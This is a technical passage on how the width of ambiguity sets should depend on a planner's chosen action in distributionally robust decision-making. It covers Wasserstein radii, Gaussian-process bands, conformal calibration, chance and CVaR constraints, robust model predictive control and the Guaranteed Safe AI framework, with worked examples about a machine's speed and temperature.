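Qu and colleagues derive such a radius from offline data, a fixed record of past actions and outcomes. For each recorded action x_i, the empirical distribution μ_i gives equal probability to each of the N_i outcomes observed there. The nominal distribution at any action x is a weighted average of these:

P̂(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) μ_i

The weights are nonnegative, add up to 1, and put everything on μ_i when x = x_i.

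Two constants, c₁ and c₂, limit how fast the distributions change with the action. If an action is a distance d from the nearest recorded action, the nominal distributions at the two actions are at most c₁ × d apart in Wasserstein distance. The true distribution, Q(x), changes by at most c₂ × d over any distance d. The planner can calculate c₁ because it built the nominal distributions, but c₂ is an assumption about the world.

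The proof of uniform coverage goes from the nominal distribution at x to the true one by way of the nearest recorded action x_i:

1. From P̂(x) to P̂(x_i) is at most c₁ × d.
2. From P̂(x_i) to Q(x_i) is at most s, the error that comes from having only finitely many outcomes at x_i.
3. From Q(x_i) to Q(x) is at most c₂ × d.

By the triangle inequality, the distance from P̂(x) to Q(x) is at most the sum of the three. Qu and colleagues then replace d by its largest possible value D, the distance from the most remote available action to the record. This gives one radius for all actions:

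r = (c₁ + c₂) × D + s

The first part is the covering term, which shrinks only when the planner records actions closer to the remote ones. More outcomes at the actions already on record do not reduce it. The second part is the statistical term. With M recorded actions, n outcomes at each, outcomes of dimension k and an allowed failure probability δ, it is

s = ( ln(c₃M / δ) / (c₄n) )^(1/k),

where c₃ and c₄ are constants that do not depend on the data. M appears because the bound must hold at all recorded actions together.

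The exponent 1/k is too large for single-number outcomes (k = 1). It implies an error that shrinks like 1/n, but the error in the average of n outcomes usually shrinks like 1/√n, and the Wasserstein distance is at least the difference in means. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, corrects this by giving the exponent as 1/max(k, 2). In higher dimensions the statistical term shrinks very slowly. Halving it takes about 4 times as many outcomes for k = 1, 8 times as many for k = 3, and 1,024 times as many for k = 10.

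The formula also performs poorly if each action appears only once in the record, as often happens when actions are continuous. Then n is 1, and a longer record doesn't shrink the statistical term. A planner can raise n by pooling outcomes from actions within a distance h of each other, but this adds up to about c₂ × h to the error.

### A radius that grows with distance

In the machine example, the record covers settings from 0 to 1 and the farthest setting is 4, so D = 3. The model's prediction changes by 1 per unit of speed and the truth by at most 2, so c₁ + c₂ = 3. The covering term is therefore 9. This fixed radius covers the truth at every setting but still lets the planner choose x = 4, the worst one.

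The same proof supports a radius that differs between actions. Qu and colleagues do not state this version, but it follows if one leaves out the last step, in which D replaces d. Writing d(x) for the distance from x to the nearest recorded action,

r(x) = (c₁ + c₂) × d(x) + s.

Coverage is still uniform, because the only random part of the argument is the statistical error at the recorded actions, and if all those errors are at most s, the bound holds at every x. With s = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 3(x − 1) beyond x = 1, which is the widening radius that keeps the planner at x = 1. The slope of 3 comes from adding 1 for the model and 2 for the truth.

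The machine's model extrapolates a trend, which a weighted average of recorded outcomes cannot do. But the proof uses only the rate at which the center changes and the center's error at the recorded actions, so the proof applies to any world model for which the planner can bound both.

Any recorded action can serve as the stepping stone, not just the nearest one. Suppose that c₂ is 1, that the statistical error is 1/√n for n recorded outcomes, and that the planner always centers the set on the outcomes recorded at the stepping stone. An action 0.1 away with 4 outcomes gives a radius of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. An action 0.3 away with 400 outcomes gives 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35, so the more distant action yields the narrower set.

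#### Extrapolating or staying with the nearest record

Qu and colleagues mention a simple center that copies the empirical distribution of the nearest recorded action. This center does not change as x moves away from that action, so c₁ = 0. In the machine example, the nominal cost beyond x = 1 is then always 4, and the radius is 0.5 + 2(x − 1). At x = 4 the robust cost is 4 + 6.5 = 10.5. The extrapolating model gives the same robust cost, 1 + 9.5 = 10.5, because its nominal cost is 3 lower but its radius is 3 larger.

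More generally, extrapolation never helps a planner that computes its radius this way. If the two centers agree at the recorded action, the triangle inequality again implies that every distribution within c₂ × d + s of the copied center is within (c₁ + c₂) × d + s of the extrapolated one. The set around the extrapolated center therefore contains the set around the copied center, and both contain the true distribution. The robust cost over the copied center's set is never higher, and it is strictly lower where the model predicts that costs will rise.

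A world model is worth extrapolating only if its error has a tighter bound than c₁ + c₂ per unit of distance. For example, if physics limits the growth of the machine model's error to 0.5 per unit of speed, a slope of 0.5 is enough for coverage. The predicted gain of 1 per unit then exceeds the growth in the margin, and the planner is right to move beyond the data. The triangle inequality alone can't give this tighter bound, because it allows for the model and the truth always moving in opposite directions.

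### Why wide sets elsewhere do no harm

A planner might worry that very wide sets at remote actions will spoil its choice among familiar ones. They do not. Let C(x) be the true expected cost of an action, R(x) its robust cost, x̂ the action with the lowest robust cost, and y any other action that someone wants to compare it with. If the sets have uniform coverage, then

C(x̂) ≤ R(x̂) ≤ R(y) ≤ C(y) + 2L × r(y).

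The first two inequalities hold for the same reasons as with a constant radius. The third holds because the true distribution and every distribution in the set at y lie within r(y) of the center. The true distribution is therefore at most 2r(y) from any distribution in the set, and their expected costs differ by at most 2L·r(y), where L is the sensitivity of cost to outcomes at y.

The chosen action therefore costs at most 2L × r(y) more than y, and this bound doesn't depend on the radius at any other action. It follows from the proof Qu and colleagues use for their bound of 2Lr with a constant radius. In the machine example, the radius at x = 1 is 0.5, so the planner's choice costs at most 4 + 1 = 5, compared with 22 for the fixed radius of 9. Guo gives a tighter bound by replacing one of the two radii with the actual error of the nominal distribution. If the model is exactly right at y,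 the loss is at most L × r(y).

An organization can take y to be its current practice, for which it usually has plenty of data. The bound then limits how much worse the new choice can be than current practice, even if the planner searched thousands of untried actions.

Making the radius too small is therefore a more serious error than making it too large. If the set is too narrow at even one bad action, the optimizer may choose that action and the guarantee against y can fail, whereas widening the set at some untried action leaves the guarantee intact. The bound is weak, though, when y is unfamiliar. If costs kept falling up to x = 4, the planner would stay at x = 1 and incur a cost of 4 instead of 1, and the bound against x = 4 would allow a loss of 19.

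### The pricing experiment

Qu and colleagues tested their constant radius on a simulated firm that sets prices for three periods in advance. Each price lies between 0 and 1, and demand in each period lies between 0 and 5. In period t, demand is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean

(1.4 − 0.2t) × (1.7 − average price).

The firm does not know this formula and sees only past prices and demands. It copies the demand distribution of the nearest recorded price and maximizes its worst-case expected revenue. In one test, the radius was 1.5 and the number of outcomes per recorded price varied. In another, there were 15 outcomes per price and the radius varied. Averaged over 10 random seeds, actual revenue in both tests was close to the best possible, fairly stable, and within the theoretical limits.

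Those limits are very loose. The theorem allows revenue to fall short of the best possible by 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3, where the sensitivity of 1 is the highest price allowed. If one ignores the caps on demand, the formula gives optimal prices of 1, 1 and about 0.18, with an expected revenue of about 2.28. Revenue cannot be negative, so any prices would satisfy a limit of 3. The guarantee would exclude some prices only if the radius were below about 1.14.

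The firm also did not compute its radius from the formula, which requires c₂, c₃ and c₄. In a simulation one can work out at least c₂, which is 1 if distance means the sum of absolute differences for both prices and demands. A real firm would have to assume a value for c₂. The experiment shows that a robust planner can price well with a hand-picked radius, but it does not test the rule for choosing the radius.

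### Gaussian-process bands

Distance to the nearest record doesn't depend on how many other records lie nearby. Planners for sequences of actions often count visits instead, and planners with neural-network models often measure how much the predictions of several models differ. *Gaussian-process regression* computes a width from the positions of all the data points. It treats the unknown function f, for example the expected cost of each action, as a random draw from a distribution over functions. A *kernel* k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values of f at two actions are related, and this relation usually weakens as the actions get farther apart.

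Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of data points, k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each data point, and λ the assumed variance of the measurement noise. The posterior variance is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

The posterior variance is small near the recorded actions and rises toward the prior variance k(x, x) far from them. Its formula contains the recorded actions but not the recorded outcomes, so for a fixed kernel a surprising outcome changes the prediction without widening the band.

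The ambiguity set needs a band that holds at all actions at once. Writing μ(x) for the posterior mean, such a band has the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β × σ(x) for every x.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, compare several formulas for β. For λ up to 1, one that a computer can evaluate directly is

β = B + (ρ / √λ) × √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Here ρ limits the size of the noise, and δ is the probability that the band fails somewhere. The smoothness assumption is that f lies in the kernel's function space and that its *norm* in that space is at most B. The norm grows as the function becomes larger or rougher.

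If the outcome's distribution has a known shape and only its mean is uncertain, β × σ(x) is a valid Wasserstein radius. Otherwise the band covers the mean but does not bound the spread or the tails.

#### The machine with a Gaussian process

Suppose the planner keeps the machine's linear model and uses a Gaussian process for the model's error. The planner has measured the error without noise at every setting from 0 to 1 and found it to be zero. With the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|), the posterior mean of the error is zero everywhere, and the posterior variance beyond x = 1 is σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−2(x − 1)).

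For this kernel, the squared norm of a function g on the range from 0 to 4 is ½[g(0)² + g(4)²] + ½∫(g′² + g²). The machine's true error is 3(x − 1) beyond x = 1, so its squared norm is ½ × 81 + ½ × (27 + 81) = 94.5 and its norm is about 9.7. Without noise, β = B, so the valid multiplier is about 9.7. Many implementations set β to 2.

| Action x | σ(x) | True cost | Robust cost, β = 2 | Robust cost, β = 9.7 |
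|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| 2 | 0.93 | 6 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 8 | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 10 | **3.0** | 10.7 |

(Bold marks the planner's choice.)

With β = 2, the width levels off too low and the planner picks the worst setting. Changing the prior variance would not fix this, because choosing the right scale requires knowing how large the error can become. The valid multiplier works here only because the calculation used the true error function, which a real planner does not have.

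The choice of kernel can matter more than the multiplier. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, describe the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|² / 2η), as the customary choice. The functions in its space are so smooth that any function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. The machine's error is zero up to x = 1 and positive beyond it, so it lies outside this space and no value of B makes the guarantee apply. Assuming that the error lies in this space rules out the kind of abrupt change that makes unfamiliar states dangerous.

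#### Bands with the wrong multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often the shortcut fails. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and, for each one, drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements between 0 and 1. On average, the function left the band with β = 2 somewhere between −2 and 2 in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

The standard deviation was 3,882, not far from the maximum possible for that average. This suggests that the band failed on almost every data set for some functions and on almost none for others. If so, a planner could rarely tell from new measurements in the same range that the band fails for its function.

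They also ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries inputs one at a time and is supposed to avoid those whose value might fall below a safety threshold. With β = 2, it tried an unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one test function. According to Scampicchio and colleagues, the valid bounds depend on quantities that are usually unknown, so practitioners typically choose the multiplier by rule of thumb.

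### Learned radii and conformal calibration

A planner can also learn the radius from past errors. Guo trains one model to predict the outcome distribution and a second to predict how wrong the first will be. *Split conformal prediction* then corrects the second model using data that model has not seen. Each data point is a task, which is a whole decision problem such as ordering stock for one product.

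1. For each of T calibration tasks, compute the actual Wasserstein distance between the predicted and the true distribution, and subtract the predicted distance.
2. Sort the T differences and take the one in position (T + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
3. For a new task, add this difference to the predicted distance. The result is the radius, or zero if it is negative.

If the new task is *exchangeable* with the calibration tasks, meaning it could equally well have appeared anywhere among them, the radius is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ. The method needs no smoothness constant, but it does need the true distributions of the calibration tasks, or a close substitute, so in practice the tasks come from simulators or repeated environments.

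It also requires at least 19 tasks to give a finite radius at a target of 95%. With 12 tasks, the position in step 2 is 13, but there are only 12 differences, so the radius is infinite. This happened in Guo's experiments on historical stock and fund returns.

On 25,000 simulated newsvendor tasks, the calibrated sets contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, though the rate ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size. The calibration had no effect on the decisions. Each task used one radius for all order quantities, so every radius Guo tried led to the same orders.

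A separate experiment varied how far the new tasks differed from the calibration tasks. Guo approximated the distances numerically and found these rates for the learned model:

| New tasks | Sets that contained the truth (target 95%) |
|---|---|
| Same range as the calibration tasks | 94.7% |
| Unseen region with low inputs | 91.0% |
| Unseen region with high inputs | 76.2% |
| Prediction model of the wrong form | 19.4% |

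The guarantee does not extend to the last three rows because those tasks are not exchangeable with the calibration tasks. These are also the tasks for which a planner most needs a wide set. Methods that keep adjusting the radius can recover, but one such method needed 123 observations to return to its target after an abrupt change in a simulated sequence. A planner that takes one irreversible action, or cannot add to its data, cannot recover this way.

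### Coverage at the action the optimizer selects

Sets that cover 95% of past cases can fail more than 5% of the time at the chosen action, even if the world does not change, because an optimizer favors actions whose costs it underestimates. Suppose twenty actions have the same true cost. Each has an independent, normally distributed estimate with the same standard error, and the planner adds 1.645 standard errors to each estimate to get an upper bound that holds with probability 95%. The planner picks the action with the lowest bound. Since the true costs are equal, that bound is too low whenever any of the twenty is, which happens 64% of the time. Adding 2.81 standard errors instead reduces this to 5%.

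Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, study the same problem for sets of outcomes rather than sets of distributions. Separate coverage for each action does not imply coverage for the chosen one, so they require *policy-coupled coverage*, which means that the set for the action the planner selects must contain the resulting outcome with the stated probability. This requirement is weaker than coverage under every possible decision rule, but they prove that the best sets under either requirement are equally useful to a cautious planner.

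The gap can reach its maximum. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a planner that picks a point (u, v) in the unit square and whose objective rewards high v. The true safety limit is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned limit is v ≤ 1, so the model's error is u. A margin of 0.9 covers this error at 90% of randomly chosen points and lowers the learned limit to v ≤ 0.1.

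The optimizer moves to the edge v = 0.1, where a slight preference for low or high u determines which corner it picks. The corner at u = 0 is safe, but at u = 1 the sum is 1.1, which breaks the true limit. If the planner's goals favor high u with probability p, the planner therefore breaks the limit with probability p. Raising coverage to 99% moves the edge to v = 0.01, but the corner at u = 1 is still unsafe.

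Thind and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of two chemical plants and a water network. A conformal margin covered 88.9% to 94.0% of random inputs, but adding it barely reduced the share of optimized decisions that broke the true limit. That share fell from 48.8% to 48.5% for one plant, from 36.6% to 35.2% for the other, and from 50.7% to 48.5% for the water network. In a further study of the two plants, coverage at the optimized decisions fell as low as 17%.

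Coverage was higher at random inputs that were equally close to the learned limit but that the optimizer had not chosen. They found this in almost every run, with a difference of 12 to 70 percentage points. The low coverage at the chosen decisions therefore comes mainly from the selection, not from a model that is bad everywhere near the limit. The problem also affects the usual Bayesian bands. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) reports that these bands had reasonable coverage on random held-out points but wildly varying coverage at the points the optimizer queried.

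#### Repairs

One repair is to give more weight to calibration data that resemble the optimizer's choices. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) develops this method for cases where a model's own predictions determine which inputs people test next. The weights are ratios of probabilities. Thind and colleagues show that these ratios do not exist when the optimizer stops exactly at a learned limit, because under their conditions random calibration data have probability zero of lying on that limit.

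*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the choice of action instead. It starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how many times more likely a new policy can make each action. The limit is determined from the safe policy's data. This controls the new policy's average risk, but the new policy still can't take any action that the safe policy never takes, since any multiple of zero is zero.

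Thind and colleagues' own method calibrates on the decisions the optimizer returns. It solves the problem for a sample of goals, checks each result in a simulator and accepts the margin only if it finds few enough violations. For a risk limit of 12%, they allowed at most 19 violations in 300 checks. They tested 22 accepted margins on new goals, and the highest violation rate was 5.0%. Calibrating one margin took 1,800 simulator runs. A planner with only offline data cannot run such checks, so it has to rely on uniform coverage and the smoothness constant it depends on.

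### Who supplies the smoothness constant

The constant has to come from someone who knows the system. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can sometimes derive a limit on the rate of change from physics or detailed simulations. They know of no way to derive the norm B from ordinary engineering knowledge, so they propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on known limits on the rate of change and the noise. The algorithm calculates the lowest possible value at one input by taking the value measured at another and subtracting both the noise limit and the rate limit times the distance between the inputs. This is the same reasoning as for the distance-based radius. The Gaussian process only helps to decide which safe input to try next.

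Data can show that a proposed constant is too small but can never prove that it is large enough. In the machine example, the cost changes by 1 per unit of speed everywhere in the record, but the true rate beyond the record is 2. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes that estimating a rate limit is about as hard as estimating the norm, and cites a finding that a fitted function's norm underestimates the true function's norm. Fiedler and colleagues add that an estimate requires measurements, which must themselves be safe to take.

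Overestimating c₂ makes the planner too cautious, and underestimating it can lead to unsafe actions. *PACSBO* (2024) makes the same observation about the norm. Suppose that each unit of machine speed also saves a known 1.5 in wages, so the true total cost is 2.5 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 4. Let the planner center its sets on the nearest record and take c₂ = 1, the rate it has seen. Its robust cost, wages included, is then 3 at x = 1 and 1.5 at x = 4, so it moves to x = 4, where the true cost is higher than its robust cost. With the correct value of 2, the robust cost at x = 4 is 4.5 and the planner stays at x = 1. If the machine can break suddenly above some speed, the expected cost jumps there and no finite constant is valid.

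In this example, the planner's choice changes at c₂ = 1.5. The planner can calculate this break-even value without knowing the true constant. Its engineers then only need to judge whether costs could rise by more than 1.5 per unit of speed, which is easier than giving the exact rate.

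## Limiting the probability of harm

A planner that minimizes robust cost will accept a serious risk if the predicted gain is large enough. For some harms, people prefer a limit that no gain can override. A *chance constraint* is a requirement that the probability of a bad event stay below a fixed limit. Let U be the set of unsafe outcomes and h the limit. The *distributionally robust chance constraint* applies the limit to every distribution in the action's ambiguity set:

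max over P in 𝒫(x) of P(Z is in U) ≤ h

The planner then chooses the action with the lowest objective value among those that meet this constraint. If the ambiguity set for that action contains the true distribution, the true probability of harm is at most h.

The sets may fail to contain the truth, which adds to the risk. With uniform coverage of 95% and a limit of 5%, the overall probability of harm is at most 5% + 95% × 5% = 9.75%. Lowering the limit to one in a million only reduces this bound to just over 5%, so a very strict limit helps little without equally strict coverage.

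### Two simple cases

The cost is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, so it jumps at the edge of the unsafe region. No finite sensitivity L can describe this jump, so the formula that adds r × L to the predicted cost does not apply. The worst-case probability of harm is still easy to find in two cases.

In a total variation ball, no event's probability differs from its nominal probability by more than the radius. If the model gives harm a probability of p̂(x), then

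worst probability of harm = p̂(x) + r(x), up to a maximum of 1.

The worst distribution moves probability r(x) from safe outcomes to an unsafe one. If the limit on the probability of harm is 5%, an action with a radius of 0.01 passes if the model predicts a probability of harm of at most 4%, and one with a radius of 0.04 passes only if the model predicts at most 1%. No action with a radius above 0.05 passes, however safe the model predicts it to be.

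In a Wasserstein ball, probability has to travel to the unsafe region, and the radius limits the average distance. Suppose every outcome that the model predicts lies at the same distance d from the nearest unsafe outcome. Call d the clearance. Moving a share q of the probability into the unsafe region uses up q × d of the allowed average distance, so

worst probability of harm = r(x) / d, up to a maximum of 1.

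If the predicted outcomes lie at different distances from harm, the worst distribution moves the nearest ones first. Suppose the radius is 0.5, with half of the outcomes at distance 2 and half at distance 10. The worst distribution moves a quarter of the probability a distance of 2, so the worst probability of harm is 25%. Dividing the radius by the average distance of 6 would give only 8%.

### A temperature limit

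Suppose a machine must stay below 100 degrees, and the model predicts exactly 90 degrees at every setting, which leaves a clearance of 10 degrees. Let the radius of the ambiguity set be 0.1 + 0.2s degrees, where s is the distance from a setting to the nearest recorded one. The upper bound on the probability of reaching 100 degrees is the radius divided by the clearance. If the limit on this probability is 5%, the radius can be at most 0.5 degrees, so the planner can choose settings up to s = 2. At s = 5, the radius is 1.1 degrees and the bound is 11%.

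| Distance s from the data | Widening radius, clearance 10 | Fixed radius 0.3, clearance 10 | Widening radius, clearance 10 + 10s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 3% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 11% | 3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 21% | 3% | 1.9% |

(Each entry is the worst probability of exceeding 100 degrees.)

A fixed radius of 0.3 bounds the probability of harm at 3% everywhere, so the planner may choose any setting. A fixed radius of 0.6 raises the bound to 6% everywhere, which exceeds the limit, so even the recorded settings fail. As long as the clearance is the same everywhere, a fixed radius allows either every setting or none. The constant part of a radius cancels when a planner compares robust costs, but it matters here because the planner compares each bound with a fixed limit.

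In the last column of the table, the model also predicts that the machine cools by 10 degrees per unit of distance from the data. The predicted clearance then grows fast enough relative to the radius that the bound stays below 2%, so every distance passes. When radius and clearance both grow steadily, the limit eventually stops the planner only if the radius grows faster than h times the clearance's growth rate, which here is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 degrees per unit.

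The 2% bound is correct if the sets contain the true distribution, so the machine's safety depends on coverage. The extra clearance comes from the extrapolation whose errors the radius is supposed to cover. If the machine stays at 90 degrees, the prediction at s = 5 is off by 50 degrees, but the radius there is 1.1. To cover even this harmless error, the radius would have to grow by 10 degrees per unit of s, and the limit would then stop the planner at about s = 0.04.

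### Why a planner spends the whole limit

A chance constraint does not reward a planner for leaving a margin below the limit. The planner therefore keeps going further until its objective stops improving or the bound reaches h. In the example with constant clearance, if output rises with s, the planner chooses exactly s = 2, where the bound is 5%.

An organization that sets a limit of 5% should therefore expect its planner to use all of it. How often harm then occurs depends on how much of the limit is predicted risk and how much is an allowance for model error. In the total variation case, the planner can accept a predicted harm probability of 4% at familiar actions with a radius of 0.01, and if the model is right, harm occurs in 4% of cases. At an unfamiliar action with a radius of 0.04, the predicted risk is at most 1%, and the rest of the limit is an allowance for error that may turn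 out to be unnecessary.

Thind and colleagues' simulations showed that an optimizer also tends to pick actions whose margin is too small. Adding a penalty on the worst-case probability of harm to the objective favors plans that reduce this probability below the limit when this barely worsens the rest of the objective, but it doesn't correct a radius that is too small.

### Conditional value-at-risk

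A chance constraint treats a machine that is one degree too hot the same as one that is 500 degrees too hot. It is also hard to solve, because the probability of harm can jump and is usually not convex in the action. Robust controllers therefore often limit the *conditional value-at-risk* instead, which is the average loss in the worst cases.

Let ℓ(x, Z) be a loss that is positive only if the outcome is unsafe, such as the temperature minus 100. The conditional value-at-risk at level h is the average of ℓ over the worst share h of cases, and it equals

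CVaR_h(ℓ) = min over t of { t + E[max(ℓ − t, 0)] / h }.

Requiring the average loss over the worst share h of cases to be at most 0 keeps the probability of harm at or below h. If harm were more likely than that, all of those cases would be harmful, and their average loss would be positive.

The requirement is stricter than the chance constraint. Suppose h is 5% and an action has a 2% chance of making the machine 10 degrees too hot but otherwise leaves it 1 degree below the limit. The worst 5% of cases then have an average loss of (2% × 10 − 3% × 1) / 5% = 3.4, so the action fails the requirement even though its 2% probability of harm is below h. If the action instead had a 2% chance of making the machine 1 degree too hot and otherwise left it 10 degrees below the limit, the average would be −5.6 and the action would pass.

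If the loss has sensitivity L, the worst value over a Wasserstein ball is at most

CVaR_h(ℓ) under the nominal distribution + r(x) × L / h.

In the temperature example with constant clearance, this is −10 + r(x) / 0.05, which is at most 0 exactly when the radius is at most 0.5, so the planner can again go up to s = 2.

### Control systems with a risk limit

Engineers use such constraints in *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans a short sequence of inputs, carries out the first one, measures the new state and plans again. An early design made the margin depend on the plan. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, combine a simple known model with a Gaussian process that learns the model's errors. To keep a quantity below b, their controller requires that

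predicted mean ≤ b − k × predicted standard deviation,

where k is 2 if the permitted probability of violation is 2.28%. The standard deviation includes the Gaussian process's posterior width at the planned states and inputs, so a plan that leads away from the data has to stay farther from the limit. The method has no ambiguity set in the strict sense. It uses one normal distribution per step, which gets wider in unfamiliar states, and Hewing and colleagues accept that this approximation gives up strict guarantees.

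In a simulation, an underwater vehicle had to change its pitch without letting it fall more than 10 degrees below the target. The controller started with no data about the water's nonlinear friction. Its first plan led through states it had never visited, and it kept a margin from the limit there. A linear controller that ignored the friction broke the limit during both upward pitch changes.

They also raced miniature cars, with 20 milliseconds to compute each plan. To save time, the controller calculated the margins from its previous plan and held them fixed while it searched for the next one. The margins still depended on planned actions, but within a single search the optimizer did not account for the wider margin that a less familiar maneuver would need. The margin was also thin, a circle around the predicted position with a radius of one standard deviation in the most uncertain direction.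 Such a circle can contain as little as 39% of a two-dimensional normal distribution. The controller applied the margin to the first 20 of 30 planned steps.

Over 20 laps, the average lap time fell from 10.32 seconds with the simple model to 9.61 seconds, and the average prediction error fell by more than half. The cars also drove more consistently and avoided most of the recurring problems that had led to small collisions with the track edge. Hewing and colleagues credit both the better model and the cautious margin, but they did not race the better model without the margin, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

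*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Mixture of Gaussian Processes* (Wu and Ning, 2025) uses an ambiguity set for disturbances that depend on the state and follow several patterns, like wind in different airflows. A mixture of Gaussian processes learns the number of patterns and predicts a weight, mean and variance for each. The set contains the distributions that combine the patterns with these weights, where each pattern has exactly the predicted mean and at most the predicted variance. The controller limits the worst-case conditional value-at-risk over this set, and Wu and Ning convert this limit exactly into second-order cone constraints. Because the set fixes the means, it doesn't account for errors in the predicted means.

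The set depends only on the state the controller has just measured, not on the planned action. It applies to the next step, where the disturbance depends on the current state. For later steps, the controller guards against every disturbance within fixed bounds, so a plan that leads into unfamiliar states gets no wider margin than any other. In 50 simulations, the average cost was 66.06, 17% lower than the 79.74 for a version with a single Gaussian process. On a simulated quadrotor, the cost was 4% lower. Wu and Ning compare costs but not how often each controller broke the limit.

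In driving, much of the uncertainty comes from perception. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) uses *evidential deep learning*, in which a neural network outputs a distribution over possible means and variances instead of a single prediction. The ambiguity set contains the normal distributions for an obstacle's position whose mean and variance lie in a region to which the network assigns 90% probability. The controller limits the average loss in the worst 10% of cases by treating the obstacle as larger by half the range of possible means plus about 1.75 times the largest possible standard deviation.

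Ham and Ahn tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with a network trained only on cars. In the familiar condition the obstacle was a car. In the unfamiliar condition it was a motorcycle, and the laser scanner sat at a different height than in training. They ran each method 100 times:

| Method | Familiar: reached goal | Familiar: collided | Unfamiliar: reached goal | Unfamiliar: collided |
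|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single predicted position | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Conditional value-at-risk, no ambiguity set | 93% | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| Wasserstein set, fixed radius 0.1 | 29% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| Evidential set | 100% | 0% | 95% | 2% |

The fixed radius was as effective as the evidential set at preventing collisions, but it often kept the car from reaching its goal, even when the obstacle was familiar. This is good evidence for varying the width, though the comparison is not clean. Ham and Ahn attribute part of the fixed radius's poor performance to that method's approximation of the loss, which often left the controller with no permitted plan.

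The evidential set depends on how the network observes the obstacle, not on the planned action. The network estimates the obstacle's position before driving starts, and the controller checks every candidate path against the same enlarged obstacle. The controller therefore leaves more room around obstacles that the network doesn't recognize, but the set doesn't steer it away from routes on which the network would recognize less.

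Two designs from 2026 let the plan move the center of the ambiguity set but not change its radius. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) decide how long a vehicle can follow a high-performance controller before it must switch to a safe backup. For each switching time, they simulate many runs with noise that depends on the state and input, and count a run as a failure if its safety margin is smaller than the radius times the margin's sensitivity to noise. They choose the latest switching time with an acceptable bound on the failure rate. They assume the set contains the true distribution, or treat the radius as a setting to tune.

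*Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for planning a vehicle's path around a human driver who may brake or go ahead. The predicted probabilities of these decisions depend on the positions of both vehicles, and therefore on the plan. The ambiguity set's radius comes from a learning bound that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded decisions. The bound concerns the average error over situations like those in the data, so on its own it doesn't limit the error in a rare situation that the planner steers into.

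### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes risk limits of this kind for AI systems in general. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model or bounds the probability that it does. The paper argues that testing alone can't give strong assurance, because conditions in use may differ from those in the tests.

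In their formal definition, the world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action, which is a single-step decision-dependent ambiguity set. They also want the world model to include all future effects that matter for safety and, if feasible, to *conservatively overapproximate* them. An overapproximation must include all behavior that can happen, which in probabilistic terms is coverage, but it may also include behavior that cannot.

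Dalrymple and colleagues give human behavior as one of the main uses for ambiguity sets. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to interpret. Instead, the world model can contain a set of possible behaviors for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. They give no formula for the width of the sets, but they warn that learned models are often confidently wrong in novel situations. They want the world model to represent its uncertainty and the range of situations in which it applies.

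For the machine with constant clearance, a certificate at s = 2 would prove that the probability of exceeding 100 degrees is at most 5% under every distribution within 0.5 degrees of the prediction. The proof can be very short, because every price λ in the dual of the inner problem gives a valid upper bound. With a cost of 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and predicted outcomes at distances d_i from the unsafe region, the bound is

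λ × r + average over i of max(0, 1 − λ × d_i).

For λ = 1/10, this is 0.5/10 + 0 = 5%. A planner can supply λ with its action, so the verifier only has to check the arithmetic, without searching for the worst distribution.

The certificate relies on the assumption that the model's error grows by at most 0.2 degrees per unit of distance, so it does not prove that the true distribution lies within 0.5 degrees of the prediction. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *verification*, which shows that a system meets its specification, from *assurance*, the broader process of determining whether it performs as intended. Such a certificate contributes to verification, but assurance also requires evidence for the assumed growth rate. Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in stating such assumptions openly, because regulators can then challenge them.

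They also suggest monitoring the AI system while it is in use and handing control to a trusted backup if the world model turns out to be inaccurate. This works only if the first signs of error come before serious harm.

One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and checks that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. If the ambiguity set widened for unfamiliar sequences, a sequence unlike any that biologists have studied could fail this check even if the model predicted it to be harmless.

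### A bound from disagreeing theories

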